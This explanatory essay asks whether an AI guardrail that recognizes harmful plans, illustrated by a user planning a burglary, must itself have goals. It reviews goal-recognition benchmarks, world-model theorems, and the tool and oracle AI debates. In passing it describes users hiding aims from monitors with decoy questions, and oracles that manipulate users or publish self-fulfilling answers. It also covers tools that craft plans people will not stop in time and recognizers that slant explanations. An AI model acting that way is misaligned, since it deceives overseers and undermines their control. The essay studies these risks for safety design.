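| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead with 10% of the actions is partly an artifact of the scoring, because a recognizer that names more goals is more likely to include the right one. GPT-OSS-20B named 4.9 goals on average, and the landmark program named 1.3. When GPT-OSS-20B had all the actions, it named only 1.3 and was still nearly always right. GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with a tenth of them. Gusmão and colleagues think GPT-4o relied on which goals seemed plausible in general rather than on the evidence. A recognizer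 like that would be no better at spotting the burglar after the third question than after the first.

It is less clear why GPT-OSS-20B did so well. In its explanations, it often worked out what the observed actions had made true and then checked which goal matched best. That requires a model of what actions do, but no search for a plan. However, the models gave these explanations after their answers, so the explanations may not describe how the models reached them. GPT-OSS-20B also generated roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per puzzle, while GPT-4o generated about 900, and some of the extra text could have involved planning. But length alone doesn't explain success, because Qwen generated even more tokens and often returned no answer.

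GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's most advanced model when Gusmão and colleagues tested it. They say it plans nearly as well as conventional planning programs, yet it failed to identify the goal in about a fifth of the puzzles even when it was shown every action. If that comparison is right, being able to plan isn't *sufficient* for recognizing plans. Newer models may well do better, and results on puzzles that come with a list of goals are only a rough guide to how well a monitor would do on real conversations.

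*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines the approaches by adding a language model to inverse planning, which runs a model of planning backward from actions to goals. On 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for an object, the combination was more accurate overall than GPT-4 alone and several other text-based systems. This suggests that explicit reasoning about plans can help a language model, although the benefit may come simply from reasoning in steps.

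### How people do it

People's judgments about one another's aims look a lot like inverse planning. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked locations. They told the participants that the dot was an alien heading for one of the locations, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each location was to be its goal. They compared the answers with an inverse planning model, which assumes the alien usually takes efficient routes, calculates how likely its path would be for each goal, and uses Bayes' rule to get the probability of each goal.

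Some of the mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the alien went around the wall, people thought it less likely to be heading for a location it could have reached faster through the gap. Similarly, if our user had an easy chance to find out about the alarm and didn't take it, that would be some evidence against burglary.

The best version of the model allowed the alien's goal to change, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers over 99 animations. But the correlation was 0.96 for a simple rule that the alien is heading for whatever it last moved toward. The difference came from a few cases in which the last step was ambiguous and only the earlier path was informative. In some of these, people rated one location nearly twice as likely as another, while the simple rule made them about equally likely. A filter that checks only a user's latest message fails in the same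 way when that message is ambiguous and only the earlier ones are informative.

Baker and colleagues found a bigger difference when they asked 23 people to predict the alien's route from a new starting point. Some aliens had repeatedly detoured through the same place, which suggested that they wanted to stop there. The correlation with people's predictions was 0.96 for a model that allowed for such stops and 0.54 for the simple rule. This experiment is closer to the burglary, where the recognizer also has to find an intermediate step that explains several separate observations.

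Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, extended inverse planning to aims that concern someone else, such as helping or hindering another person trying to climb a hill. Harmful plans are often of this kind. The burglar's plan, for example, is harmful because of what it does to the neighbor.

These results show that people's answers match those of a planning model, but they don't show that people run a planner to get them. The mazes were also very simple, and the participants knew from the start that the dot had a goal.

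Infants seem to understand goals before they can do much planning of their own. According to Baker and colleagues, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others found that infants of six to twelve months expect even simple moving shapes to reach their goals efficiently, and to change route if the surroundings change. Given any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal, the infants could also infer the third. Gergely and his colleagues explained this by a "teleological stance", which relates actions to goals and surroundings without attributing beliefs or desires. Liu and Spelke (2016) say that by the age of five, children attribute beliefs and desires and assume that people plan for the best result, but that the origins of this ability remain an open question.

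There is a long-standing dispute about how people infer someone else's aim. According to simulation theory, we use our own decision-making. We imagine having a burglar's beliefs and desires, see what we would decide to do, and attribute that decision to him instead of acting on it. According to theory-theory, we apply general knowledge about how minds work, much as a forecaster predicts rain from knowledge of the atmosphere. If simulation theory is right, people use their ability to plan whenever they recognize a plan. Rabinowitz and colleagues accept that we may sometimes simulate others, but they also mention a prominent argument that we rely instead on high-level models of others' beliefs and desires.

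The maze experiments don't settle this. Baker and colleagues call their model an "intuitive theory", but they also propose that people use the same kind of mechanism to plan and to infer goals, which is closer to simulation. The theory and simulation accounts predict the same answers whenever the observer would have taken the same route as the alien. The infant results are a little harder for simulation theory to explain, since a six-month-old has presumably had little practice at finding routes, but the infant might have an inborn ability to plan that it can't yet use to move around.

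Even if people always simulate, that doesn't mean machines have to. The landmark program recognizes goals by counting, without imagining being the actor.

### New plans and hidden aims

Suppose a burglar offers free house-sitting through an app so that owners will give him their keys and alarm codes. A system that compares his questions with a library of break-in plans would probably classify them as house-sitting, because the library has no entry for this trick. A planner can derive the trick if its list of actions includes offering to house-sit and records that house-sitters get keys. This is the main advantage of deriving plans instead of storing them. The disadvantage is that someone has to describe all the relevant actions, which is feasible when modeling a hacker with nine possible actions per server but not for everything a chatbot user might do.

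Trained networks work better on cases that resemble their training. ToMnet worked with new actors and new mazes, but it made better predictions about the kind of actor it had trained on. GRNet, a similar network described by Gusmão and colleagues, learns to name goals from example plans. It is fast and accurate but needs training data from each domain. A language model is trained on text about a much wider range of schemes, so it might connect house-sitting with theft even if nobody had listed the trick. The puzzles don't test this, because they always include the true goal among the options.

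Most of these methods assume that an actor behaves more or less efficiently, so a user who expects to be watched can hide their aim by adding harmless questions. Suppose innocent users are twice as likely as ordinary burglars to ask each of these questions: what cats eat, how to water orchids and when the recycling goes out. If our burglar asks all three, a simple recognizer will lower its estimate from 37.5% to 7%. But if burglars have learned to ask such questions as often as everyone else, the questions are not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 37.5%. Choosing between these estimates requires the recognizer to model what the burglar expects it to conclude.

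Planning programs can represent this kind of reasoning. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström have a robot choose actions that make its goal as clear as possible to an observer, and they discuss how the robot could estimate the observer's point of view. A burglar wants to hide the goal, so a recognizer could look for plans that reach a harmful goal while keeping an observer unsure. That takes more planning than recognizing an honest actor, because the recognizer has to work out the deception as well as the burglary.

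Researchers have long known about this difficulty. Azarewicz and colleagues (1986), in *Plan Recognition for Airborne Tactical Decision Making*, built a prototype to recognize the plans of enemy forces and were still working on how to handle "elusive goals". More recent experiments mostly avoid the problem. Rabinowitz and colleagues let their system, ToMnet, observe the whole maze and every move, and left distinguishing helpful actors from adversarial ones to future work. Gusmão and colleagues hid some of the actions but made sure that all the visible ones were accurate and belonged to the actor's plan, so there were no decoys. A system could score well on any of these tests and still miss a plan that someone is deliberately hiding.

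### A planner inside a recognizer

A recognizer doesn't always have to plan. To recognize a familiar plan, such as an ordinary burglary, it only needs to know which steps serve which goals, and this knowledge can come from a plan library written by a person, a table of landmarks or training. But planning is usually involved at some point. Someone worked out the entries in the library, and the actors in ToMnet's first goal-inference experiment calculated their own routes.

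When a plan is new or well hidden, stored knowledge is less useful, and the recognizer has to work out how the steps could fit together. The steps the user has already supplied help, but the recognizer still has to fill in the rest, which is itself planning. In the worst case, the supplied steps may save no work. Gusmão and colleagues note that goal recognition by running a planner is no easier than planning.

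The best recognizers may well contain planners, but using a planner as a subroutine doesn't make the whole system an agent. When Ramírez and Geffner's program evaluates 20 goals, it produces 40 plans, many of them for incompatible ends. It keeps only the plans' costs, which it uses to calculate a probability for each goal. Chess commentators similarly use an engine to find the best move for White and then for Black, which doesn't give the commentary system the goal of making both players win.

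By the working definition, whether a system is goal-directed depends on why it selects its outputs. The planner selects a burglary plan because the plan would get the silver, but the whole program reports 37.5% because the costs and priors imply that number, and it would report the same number if nobody read it. The program also fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because its answer would not change if its reports affected the world differently. Slower alarms would change the answer, but only by changing what a burglar should do.

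The planner makes the program easier to misuse. Someone could turn it into an agent with a competent planner by adding a few lines of code that carry out the optimal burglary plan instead of discarding it. A recognizer that only counts landmarks would need much more work, since it never produces a complete plan.

This defense relies on being able to read the code and check that the program doesn't use the plans for anything else. Nobody can point to the place where a language model discards the burglar's plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites several studies in which language models planned their own text ahead, settling on later words before producing the ones in between. The same machinery might work out both what the burglar will do next and what the model itself will write next. That wouldn't make the model an agent, since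 planning a sentence is different from planning to change the world, but we can't assume that working out the burglar's plan is as separate from the model's own planning as it is in Ramírez and Geffner's program.

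## Does forecasting harm require a world model, and does a world model bring goals?

Once a recognizer suspects a burglary, it usually still has to forecast what granting the next request would do. Sometimes it can rely on past patterns instead. If past burglars often asked about a neighbor's schedule and then about alarms, a recognizer could become suspicious of the next user who does the same, without knowing why a burglar would want the schedule.

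Pattern matching doesn't work when the request is unusual. Suppose the user has asked about alarms and silver, then asks for help writing a friendly note inviting the neighbor to dinner across town on Thursday. If the neighbor accepts, the house will be empty that evening. But a recognizer that only matches patterns would judge a burglary less likely after this request, because people who invite their neighbors to dinner rarely rob them. To catch this user, the recognizer has to predict what the neighbor would do if invited and what the neighbor would do otherwise.

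### Association and intervention

Researchers who study causation would say the pattern-matcher has learned an association, while catching the dinner invitation requires predicting the effect of an intervention. The association, P(burglary | refuse), measures how often a burglary follows when an assistant happened to refuse. P(burglary | do(refuse)) is the probability of a burglary if we *made* the assistant refuse, whoever was asking.

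The two can be very different. Suppose an older assistant refused most users who looked suspicious and a few who didn't, and someone recorded what 10,000 of them did next.

| Users | Response | Number of users | Burglaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Refused | 900 | 90 |
| Suspicious | Answered | 100 | 20 |
| Ordinary | Refused | 900 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Answered | 8,100 | 0 |

A burglary followed 5% of the refusals (90 of 1,800) and only 0.24% of the answers (20 of 8,200). Judging by this association alone, refusing looks about 20 times as dangerous as answering. But the assistant refused 90% of suspicious users and only 10% of ordinary ones, so the people it refused were already much more likely to commit a burglary. Among suspicious users, 20% of those who got an answer committed a burglary, compared with 10% of those who were refused. If the assistant had answered all 10,000 users,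 we would expect 200 burglaries, and if it had refused them all, we would expect 100. Refusing therefore halves the risk, but a guardrail that relied on the association would wrongly favor answering.

### What the theorems prove

A system that faced only a few cases could give the right answers about interventions without containing anything we would call a world model. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this becomes impossible when the system has to cope with enough changes in its surroundings.

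They consider a system that makes one decision and gets a score for it. The decision can't affect the events that determine the score, as when someone files a prediction and checks it later. They then imagine setting or shifting individual variables in the system's surroundings in every possible way, including at random, and telling the system what changed. If the system still makes the best decision every time, then anyone who knows its decisions and the scoring rule can reconstruct all the causes that bear on the score, along with their probabilities. This holds for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones in which some variable happens to make no difference to the average score.

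The proof finds the point at which the system's decision changes. Suppose a system labels each user "flag" or "pass", and missing a burglary is twice as bad as a false alarm. It should then flag a user when the probability of a burglary is above one third. We want to find *p*, the probability of a burglary if someone empties the neighbor's house. We tell the system that someone will empty the house with probability *q*, and will otherwise make a burglary impossible. The overall probability of a burglary is then *q* × *p*. If we raise *q* from zero and the system starts flagging at *q* = 2/3, then *p* must be 1/2. We can do something similar with the house occupied. If we get a different probability, the system's decisions reflect that an empty house makes burglary more or less likely.

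If a system's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, we can still derive an approximate causal model from them. While the shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

Richens and Everitt call these systems agents, but their mathematics also covers ordinary classifiers. The fitted refuser learned only from labeled examples, but if it kept giving the right labels after every change, it would have to contain a causal model, whether or not it had goals.

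Real recognizers don't meet these conditions. None copes with every possible change, and Richens and Everitt expect a system that copes with fewer changes to reveal only part of the causal picture. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the outcome, which excludes a system that refuses, since a refusal can prevent a burglary. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the outcome.

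Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for systems that take a series of actions. They assume a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, in which the agent can see everything and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal made up of as many as *n* steps, and for every such goal it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, and the error is limited:

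|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again relies on the point where an agent switches from one choice to another. Imagine a robot that picks locks. We ask it to try the same lock 100 times and let it choose whether to aim for at most *r* successes or more than *r*. If it succeeds 30% of the time, a perfect robot will choose "more than *r*" when *r* is small and switch to "at most *r*" when *r* reaches about 30. An observer can use the switching point to estimate how likely the lock is to open. For an imperfect agent with δ at 5%, the formula allows an error of up to 22 percentage points when *n* is 10, and just under 7 when *n* is 100.

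The result doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can choose perfectly without a world model, because it only has to identify which action is most likely to work, not how likely that is. Something similar may be true of recognizers. The immediate effect of answering the burglar is that he learns something, which is easy to predict and harmless in itself, while the harm comes several steps later.

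The proofs in both of these papers assume that the agent does well on every task in some large set. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that it does well on average, and also covers agents that can't see everything. That is closer to our case, since a recognizer can't see what a user intends. Nayebi's agent makes its predictions through a signal that has no effect on its surroundings, and it can't do well on them without keeping a memory that supports prediction. Here too, the need for a model comes from having to predict well.

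Nayebi also points out that an agent doesn't have to detect distinctions that its tasks never test. A monitor tested only on ordinary burglaries could get a perfect score even if it had no model of how a dinner invitation can leave a house empty.

### Does the argument work in reverse?

These theorems show that a competent system has a world model, but they don't show that a system with a world model has goals.

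Richens and Everitt prove that, given an accurate causal model, one can calculate the best decision for *any* scoring rule that depends on the variables in it. This explains why people worry about world models, since a good model of burglary would help someone commit a burglary. But the scoring rule has to come from outside the model. The same model gives the burglar's best move if we score outcomes by how much silver he gets, and the neighbor's best move if we score them by how much silver stays in the house. The model therefore can't be what makes a system prefer one scoring rule to the other.

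There are also world models that aren't agents. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the examples of a weather emulator and a video generator, which can predict how a situation develops without containing a planner. This can be true even when the model predicts something that has goals, unlike the weather. ToMnet, the network that observed actors in mazes, predicted their goal-seeking behavior without pursuing their goals.

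The position paper *Bounded Alignment* (2025) comes close to arguing the reverse. It claims that an intelligent agent's world model constantly turns perception into predictions and recommendations that depend on the agent's own state and on what it can do, rather than serving as a passive oracle for some higher-level decision-maker. This may describe animals well, and perhaps future AI agents, but it describes a model inside something that already has drives, so it gives us little reason to think that a model built without drives would develop them. *Active Inference* (2026) discusses another approach that puts beliefs and preferences into one model and uses both to choose actions, but even there the preferences are a separate component.

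In practice, world models are often paired with goals because engineers build them into goal-directed agents. *Social World Models* (2025) describes a method called Foresee and Act, in which one language model proposes an action, another predicts how other people would respond, and the first then revises its action. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tries both keeping a language world model separate from the agent and combining the two, and argues that a capable general agent should be able to both model the world and act in it. So if a company has built an excellent world model, there is some reason to expect an agent soon, even though having a world model doesn't imply having an agent.

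### Can a system learn about causes without acting?

Forecasting might also require agency because of how a system learns. If a system can learn what causes what only by trying things out, then a good forecaster must have been an agent at some point, or at least have behaved like one.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against LawZero's plan on the grounds that without causal assumptions or actions, no amount of data can show why two things go together. The first might cause the second, the second might cause the first, something else might cause both, or the way we selected the cases might have created the pattern.

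That is correct, but it allows assumptions in place of actions. We worked out the effect of refusing from the table of 10,000 users without refusing anyone ourselves. We compared suspicious users with other suspicious users, and assumed that nothing else made people both more likely to be refused and more likely to commit a burglary. If the old assistant had also refused people for some unrecorded reason, our answer could be wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that hidden common causes like this can make an effect impossible to work out unless researchers measure them, run experiments or make further assumptions. Researchers can use formal rules, called the do-calculus, to determine when observations and experiments together are enough.

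A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests two easy assumptions, that causes usually come before their effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing caused another. The first doesn't help much, because the refusals in our table came before the burglaries and the association was still misleading. The second is more useful, because people have written a great deal about what alarms, locks and empty houses do. Another commenter objects that a system relying on this would only be indexing human knowledge, which isn't science. That may be a serious problem for an AI meant to cure diseases, but a recognizer mostly needs to know what burglars and locksmiths already know.

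A system can also learn from others' experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network to imitate records of an expert working with five variables, A to E, that affected one another in unknown ways. The expert set each variable in turn to see what happened, then used what it had learned to make one of them as large as possible. The records never included a case in which D affected E. The researchers then tested the network on new systems in which D was the main influence on E. The network did its own experiments, found the link, and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to rules based on correlations. A language model that had only learned to predict text could also pick up such strategies from a few examples with explanations.

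This is good evidence that a system can learn *how* to investigate causes without ever having acted. But the network still had to experiment during the test, and Lampinen and colleagues found that observing the new system wasn't enough. A recognizer would have the same problem with a new kind of alarm that nobody had written about. Someone, though not necessarily the recognizer, would have to try the alarm. Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier work in which a network inferred causal structure from data that included interventions it hadn't made.

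People may be a misleading guide to whether an AI must act in the world to model it. According to *Causality in the human niche* (2025), organisms have brains and form internal models because they act in the world. This explains why evolution gave us causal models, but evolution couldn't use written records, as AI training can. Acting doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports that AI agents doing scientific research could fix a system they couldn't explain, and that they sometimes obtained the evidence they needed but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

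### Predicting, acting and forecasting real events

Some earlier evidence suggested that training a model to act makes it worse at predicting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The assistants did better on benchmarks and wrote better long texts, but they were worse at predicting the next token in arbitrary documents. Li and colleagues suggested that a model must limit its own randomness by following an implicit blueprint to write something long and coherent. They thought the trade-off might be fundamental.

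Predicting the next token is very different from predicting events, so training a model to act could make it worse at the first without making it worse at the second. A model with a settled way of writing will be bad at guessing how a stranger would phrase a sentence, but it could still know very well what a burglar would do with an empty house. If training to act also made models worse at predicting events, that would be encouraging for anyone who wants a forecaster without goals, because the best predictor would be one that nobody had trained to act.

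Later forecasting results suggest that training models to act hasn't made them much worse at forecasting. In February 2026, the forecasting tournament organizer Metaculus announced that human forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were about as good as skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, compares the tournaments to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head contests.

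These forecasters are usually built around models like ChatGPT and Claude, which have had the kind of training that Li and colleagues thought harmed prediction. They also do more than predict. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking one of them whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, its scaffold had sent out three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. A system like this looks for information in order to make a good forecast, so its success doesn't show whether a system without goals could do as well. To find out, one would have to give the same evidence to a model trained only to predict and see whether it did worse, and by how much.

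Most tournament questions are also easier than the recognizer's question because they are about what *will* happen, while a recognizer has to predict what would happen if it answered. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Even the correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. In our table, the answer to "If the assistant refuses, will there be a burglary?" is misleading because, as before, the assistant refused suspicious people far more often than ordinary ones. The institute is using a strategy game, Freeciv, to test forecasts of causal effects, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real burglary.

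### Representing a standard and caring about it

Even a perfect forecast isn't enough to judge whether an outcome is harmful, because that also requires a standard of harm. It might seem that only a system with its own values could have such a standard.

People often apply standards they don't share. An inspector with no religious beliefs can check whether a kitchen is kosher, and a lawyer can tell a client that a plan is illegal while thinking the law is foolish. Similarly, a recognizer could predict whether people would call an outcome harmful without itself caring whether the outcome happened.

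The inspector has written rules, though, and harm is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues say it seems impossible to state formally how right and wrong behavior differ without listing every case. Suppose the silver belongs to the user, and the neighbor borrowed it and won't give it back. No list is likely to include this case, so the recognizer has to extend the standard to it. It could learn from many other human judgments to predict what people would say about this one. The neighbor and the user would presumably disagree, but the developers can decide whose judgment counts, and the recognizer then has only a prediction to make.

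Some philosophers believe that anyone who sincerely judges something wrong must be at least slightly motivated to avoid it. If they are right, a recognizer with no such motivation isn't making a moral judgment when it labels a burglary harmful. That affects what we should call the label, but it doesn't make the label less accurate.

We could test whether a recognizer cares about a standard or only represents it by asking it to rate outcomes by a different standard, such as the burglar's. A recognizer that only represents standards would rate the dinner invitation highly, and its forecast of what the neighbor will do on Thursday would stay the same. A recognizer that cared about the neighbor would have a reason to refuse, or to claim that the invitation wouldn't work. We could therefore trust the first recognizer's forecasts more, but it would also be more useful to a burglar who got hold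 of it.

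## What did the debates over tool AI and oracle AI settle?

People were arguing about AI that works things out and leaves the acting to someone else well before today's chatbots. In the best-known exchange, in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit concerned with unfriendly AI that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute. According to LessWrong's *Holden Karnofsky*, the critique became the most upvoted article ever on that forum.

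### Google Maps

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints Karnofsky's complaint that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Google Maps has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to get people to take its routes.

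Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter, given a set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. If you asked a tool how to stop burglars from getting the neighbor's silver, it might list both installing a louder alarm and stealing the silver first, and you would buy the alarm. As long as programmers can separate the two steps, they can build a tool instead of an agent by having the program display the action rather than execute it.

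Google Maps finds routes without pursuing them, which is a good reason to think that finding plans doesn't by definition require pursuing them. It is weaker evidence that a tool could be *generally* intelligent. Karnofsky thought one could, partly because nearly all existing software can run as a tool. It also seemed to him that intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them, though he said he wasn't highly confident of this. To the objection that a tool would have to act to collect data, he replied that it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend that someone collect more.

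Yudkowsky had already argued, in an essay Karnofsky quotes, that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* gives a general version of this argument. Of the many things a system could believe, few are correct, so whatever selects the correct ones is an optimization process with the goal of correct beliefs.

If predicting accurately counts as having a goal, every accurate recognizer has one, and the answer to our question is trivially yes. This is the same kind of goal that the critic had in Kenton and colleagues' analysis. But to be an agent by the working definition, a recognizer would have to choose its number based on what would happen after someone read it.

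### When the output is a plan

Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky was mostly about engineering. According to LessWrong's summary, he listed several ways a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent. Google Maps can use a standard search method because roads form a known network and each stretch has a known distance or travel time. A general tool would have too many possible plans to check, so its answer would depend partly on which plans the shortcuts in its search turned up.

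Yudkowsky used the example of Rubik's Cube, for which researchers needed about 30 years to develop a program that can solve any position in at most 20 moves. He argued that a tool that could do better would have to be capable of original research and of writing its own programs, even if it only displayed its results.

The display step is also harder than it sounds. If someone asks a chess program why it recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A useful tool has to choose what to tell the user, so it needs a standard for choosing. If that standard is how accurate the user's beliefs become, the tool is selecting words for their effect on a person, which is consequentialist selection.

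Stuart Armstrong, who also replied to Karnofsky, argues in *Tools versus agents* that the ability to summarize is nearly the whole problem. Even if a superintelligent tool's best plan for a large goal led to killing all humans, the plan would probably list only steps such as funding a certain laboratory and sending a certain email to a politician. People could judge the plan only by the summary. If the tool scores summaries by whether people will later agree that they were good, the highest-scoring plan might end by changing people's minds so that they agree.

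Armstrong also argues that a tool would have to produce tempting plans. A plan to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude would fail because people would become suspicious and stop before it achieved anything. Plans would score well only if nobody wanted to stop them until it was too late. He concludes that a tool is only slightly safer than an agent.

The argument about tempting plans depends on what *P* measures. If the tool scores each plan by what would happen if someone carried it out in full, people's suspicions don't affect the score. The problem arises when the tool scores a plan by what will happen once people have *seen* it. A commenter on Armstrong's post makes this distinction, and it seems right. But whoever writes *P* must then be very careful, because they can easily ask "what will happen if you give us this advice?" when they mean "what will happen if we follow this advice?"

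### When the output is a number or a refusal

A recognizer avoids some problems of a tool that proposes plans, because it outputs a probability, such as a 44% chance that a user is a burglar. A probability is not a plan that someone could carry out, and it doesn't need a summary. Yudkowsky challenged designers to write down the mathematics of a safe tool instead of describing it in reassuring English. For a predictor, much of that mathematics already exists, since scoring by log likelihood rewards reporting the true frequency. We can also check the predictions against outcomes. If the recognizer is well calibrated, about 44% of the users it gives a 44% chance of being burglars will turn out to be burglars.

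Some of Yudkowsky's worries still apply. To recognize an unfamiliar plan, a system may have to search for ways the requests could fit together, and it will miss plans that its search shortcuts don't find. The scoring formula defines a good answer, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will give good answers to requests unlike those in training. Predictions about rare or unreported harms are also hard to check.

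The problem with summaries also arises if the recognizer has to explain to an operator why it flagged a user. If its training rewards persuasive explanations, it may learn to leave out innocent explanations for the user's behavior, such as the fact that the user is feeding the neighbor's cat.

Yudkowsky's reply mainly concerns the engineering reading of "requires". It is much more convincing for a system that proposes plans than for one that reports a probability or refuses. A refusal also affects what happens next, which raises a separate question about steering events.

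### Answers that make themselves true

An oracle AI only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky insisted that his tools were different, because he took an oracle to be an agent that people had either locked in a box or carefully designed to want to be helpful. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) instead defines an oracle by what it can do, as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper found that controlling even such a limited AI was a considerable challenge. It covers physical isolation, the danger that an oracle would manipulate the people around it, and which questions might be safe to ask.

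Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares oracles and tools with "genies", which carry out a command and wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which pursue broad goals without waiting for commands. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarizes the book's pages on oracles. Bostrom grants that oracles are easy to confine and that some of their answers are easy to check. But an oracle might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or make the world simpler so that its answers were more often right. Even an oracle that worked perfectly would give its owner enormous power. This last concern applies to any useful oracle, while the first two assume that the oracle selects answers to improve its score.

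An oracle can change the world just by publishing an answer. In performative prediction, publishing a prediction changes the thing predicted. Suppose an oracle posts the probability that someone will burgle a certain house this week. If the posted probability is below 50%, thieves ignore it, and the true probability is 20%. If it is 50% or higher, thieves take it as a tip that the house is easy to rob, and the true probability is 95%. The oracle would therefore be correct if it published either 20% or 95%.

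*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) states the general condition. If *A* is what we already know, *B* is the event and *p* is the published number, then a self-consistent answer satisfies

P(*B* | *A*, answer = *p*) = *p*.

The paper points out that this equation usually has several solutions, and that choosing among them is an act.

A rule that rewards accuracy can give the worse solution a higher score. With log likelihood, the oracle's expected score is about −0.50 if it publishes 20% and −0.20 if it publishes 95%, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. An oracle that chose its answer to get the best score would therefore publish 95% and cause a burglary that probably wouldn't have happened otherwise, even though it didn't lie or care about the silver.

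It is less clear that a predictor would choose its answers this way if nobody designed it to. In an online debate about tool AI, one commenter argues that this would take a special design, in which the system considers how giving each answer would affect that answer's accuracy. Another replies that a general predictor has plenty of data about its own behavior, so it might take the effects of its answers into account like any other fact. The second commenter has a point, but knowing that publishing 95% would attract thieves isn't yet a reason to publish it. Something in the system or its training also has to favor answers with that effect.

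### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a design meant to be safe even if the oracle's goals could lead it to manipulate people. Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will read its answer, because it is scored only on the occasions when a separate mechanism hides the answer from everyone. The score depends on how the hidden answer compares with what happened.

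For our house, suppose the mechanism randomly hides one answer in a hundred. When it hides an answer, thieves get no tip, and the probability of a burglary is 20%. The oracle can't predict which answers the mechanism will hide, so its best policy is to say 20% every time. Publishing 95% would attract thieves, but the oracle would get no reward for that.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the idea with a diagram of two worlds, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. It also fails Kenton and colleagues' test for being an agent with respect to burglaries. If published numbers started to frighten thieves away instead of attracting them, its answers would stay the same. (This assumes that it cares only about the current question. If it wanted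 a high score over many questions, it could use today's published answer to make next week's hidden one easier.)

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects to this design because the assumption that nobody reads the answer becomes false once we read it. If the outcome depends on what we come to believe, the answer may be wrong about the world in which we have read it. The paper therefore keeps to the self-consistent reading, which it describes as similar to the approach in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 work.

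How serious this problem is depends on how the answer will be used. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that when we ask about future risks, we *want* predictions that turn out false because we acted on them. If the neighbor reads that there is a 44% chance of a burglary and stays home, the chance might fall to 5%, but the neighbor still needed to know the 44% figure. An insurer who wants to know how many claims to expect after the warnings go out needs the 5% figure instead.

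The prediction a guardrail needs is usually closer to the neighbor's than to the insurer's. It needs the probability of a burglary if the assistant answers, even when the assistant is going to refuse. To score that prediction as Armstrong and O'Rourke would, the operator would have to ignore the guardrail at random and let the assistant answer anyway. This would also give much better data than the table of 10,000 users, because suspicious people would be no more likely than others to have the guardrail's verdict ignored. But if the guardrail gave each of 1,000 requests a 44% chance of leading to a burglary and the operator ignored it for 1 in 100 of them, the assistant would answer ten of those requests, and about four burglaries would follow. Few companies would want to defend that, and testing this way would be out of the question for a worse crime.

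*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the answer goes unread only in an imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to hide real answers or, in our case, help real burglars. But the prediction is then only as accurate as the system's model of what would have happened.

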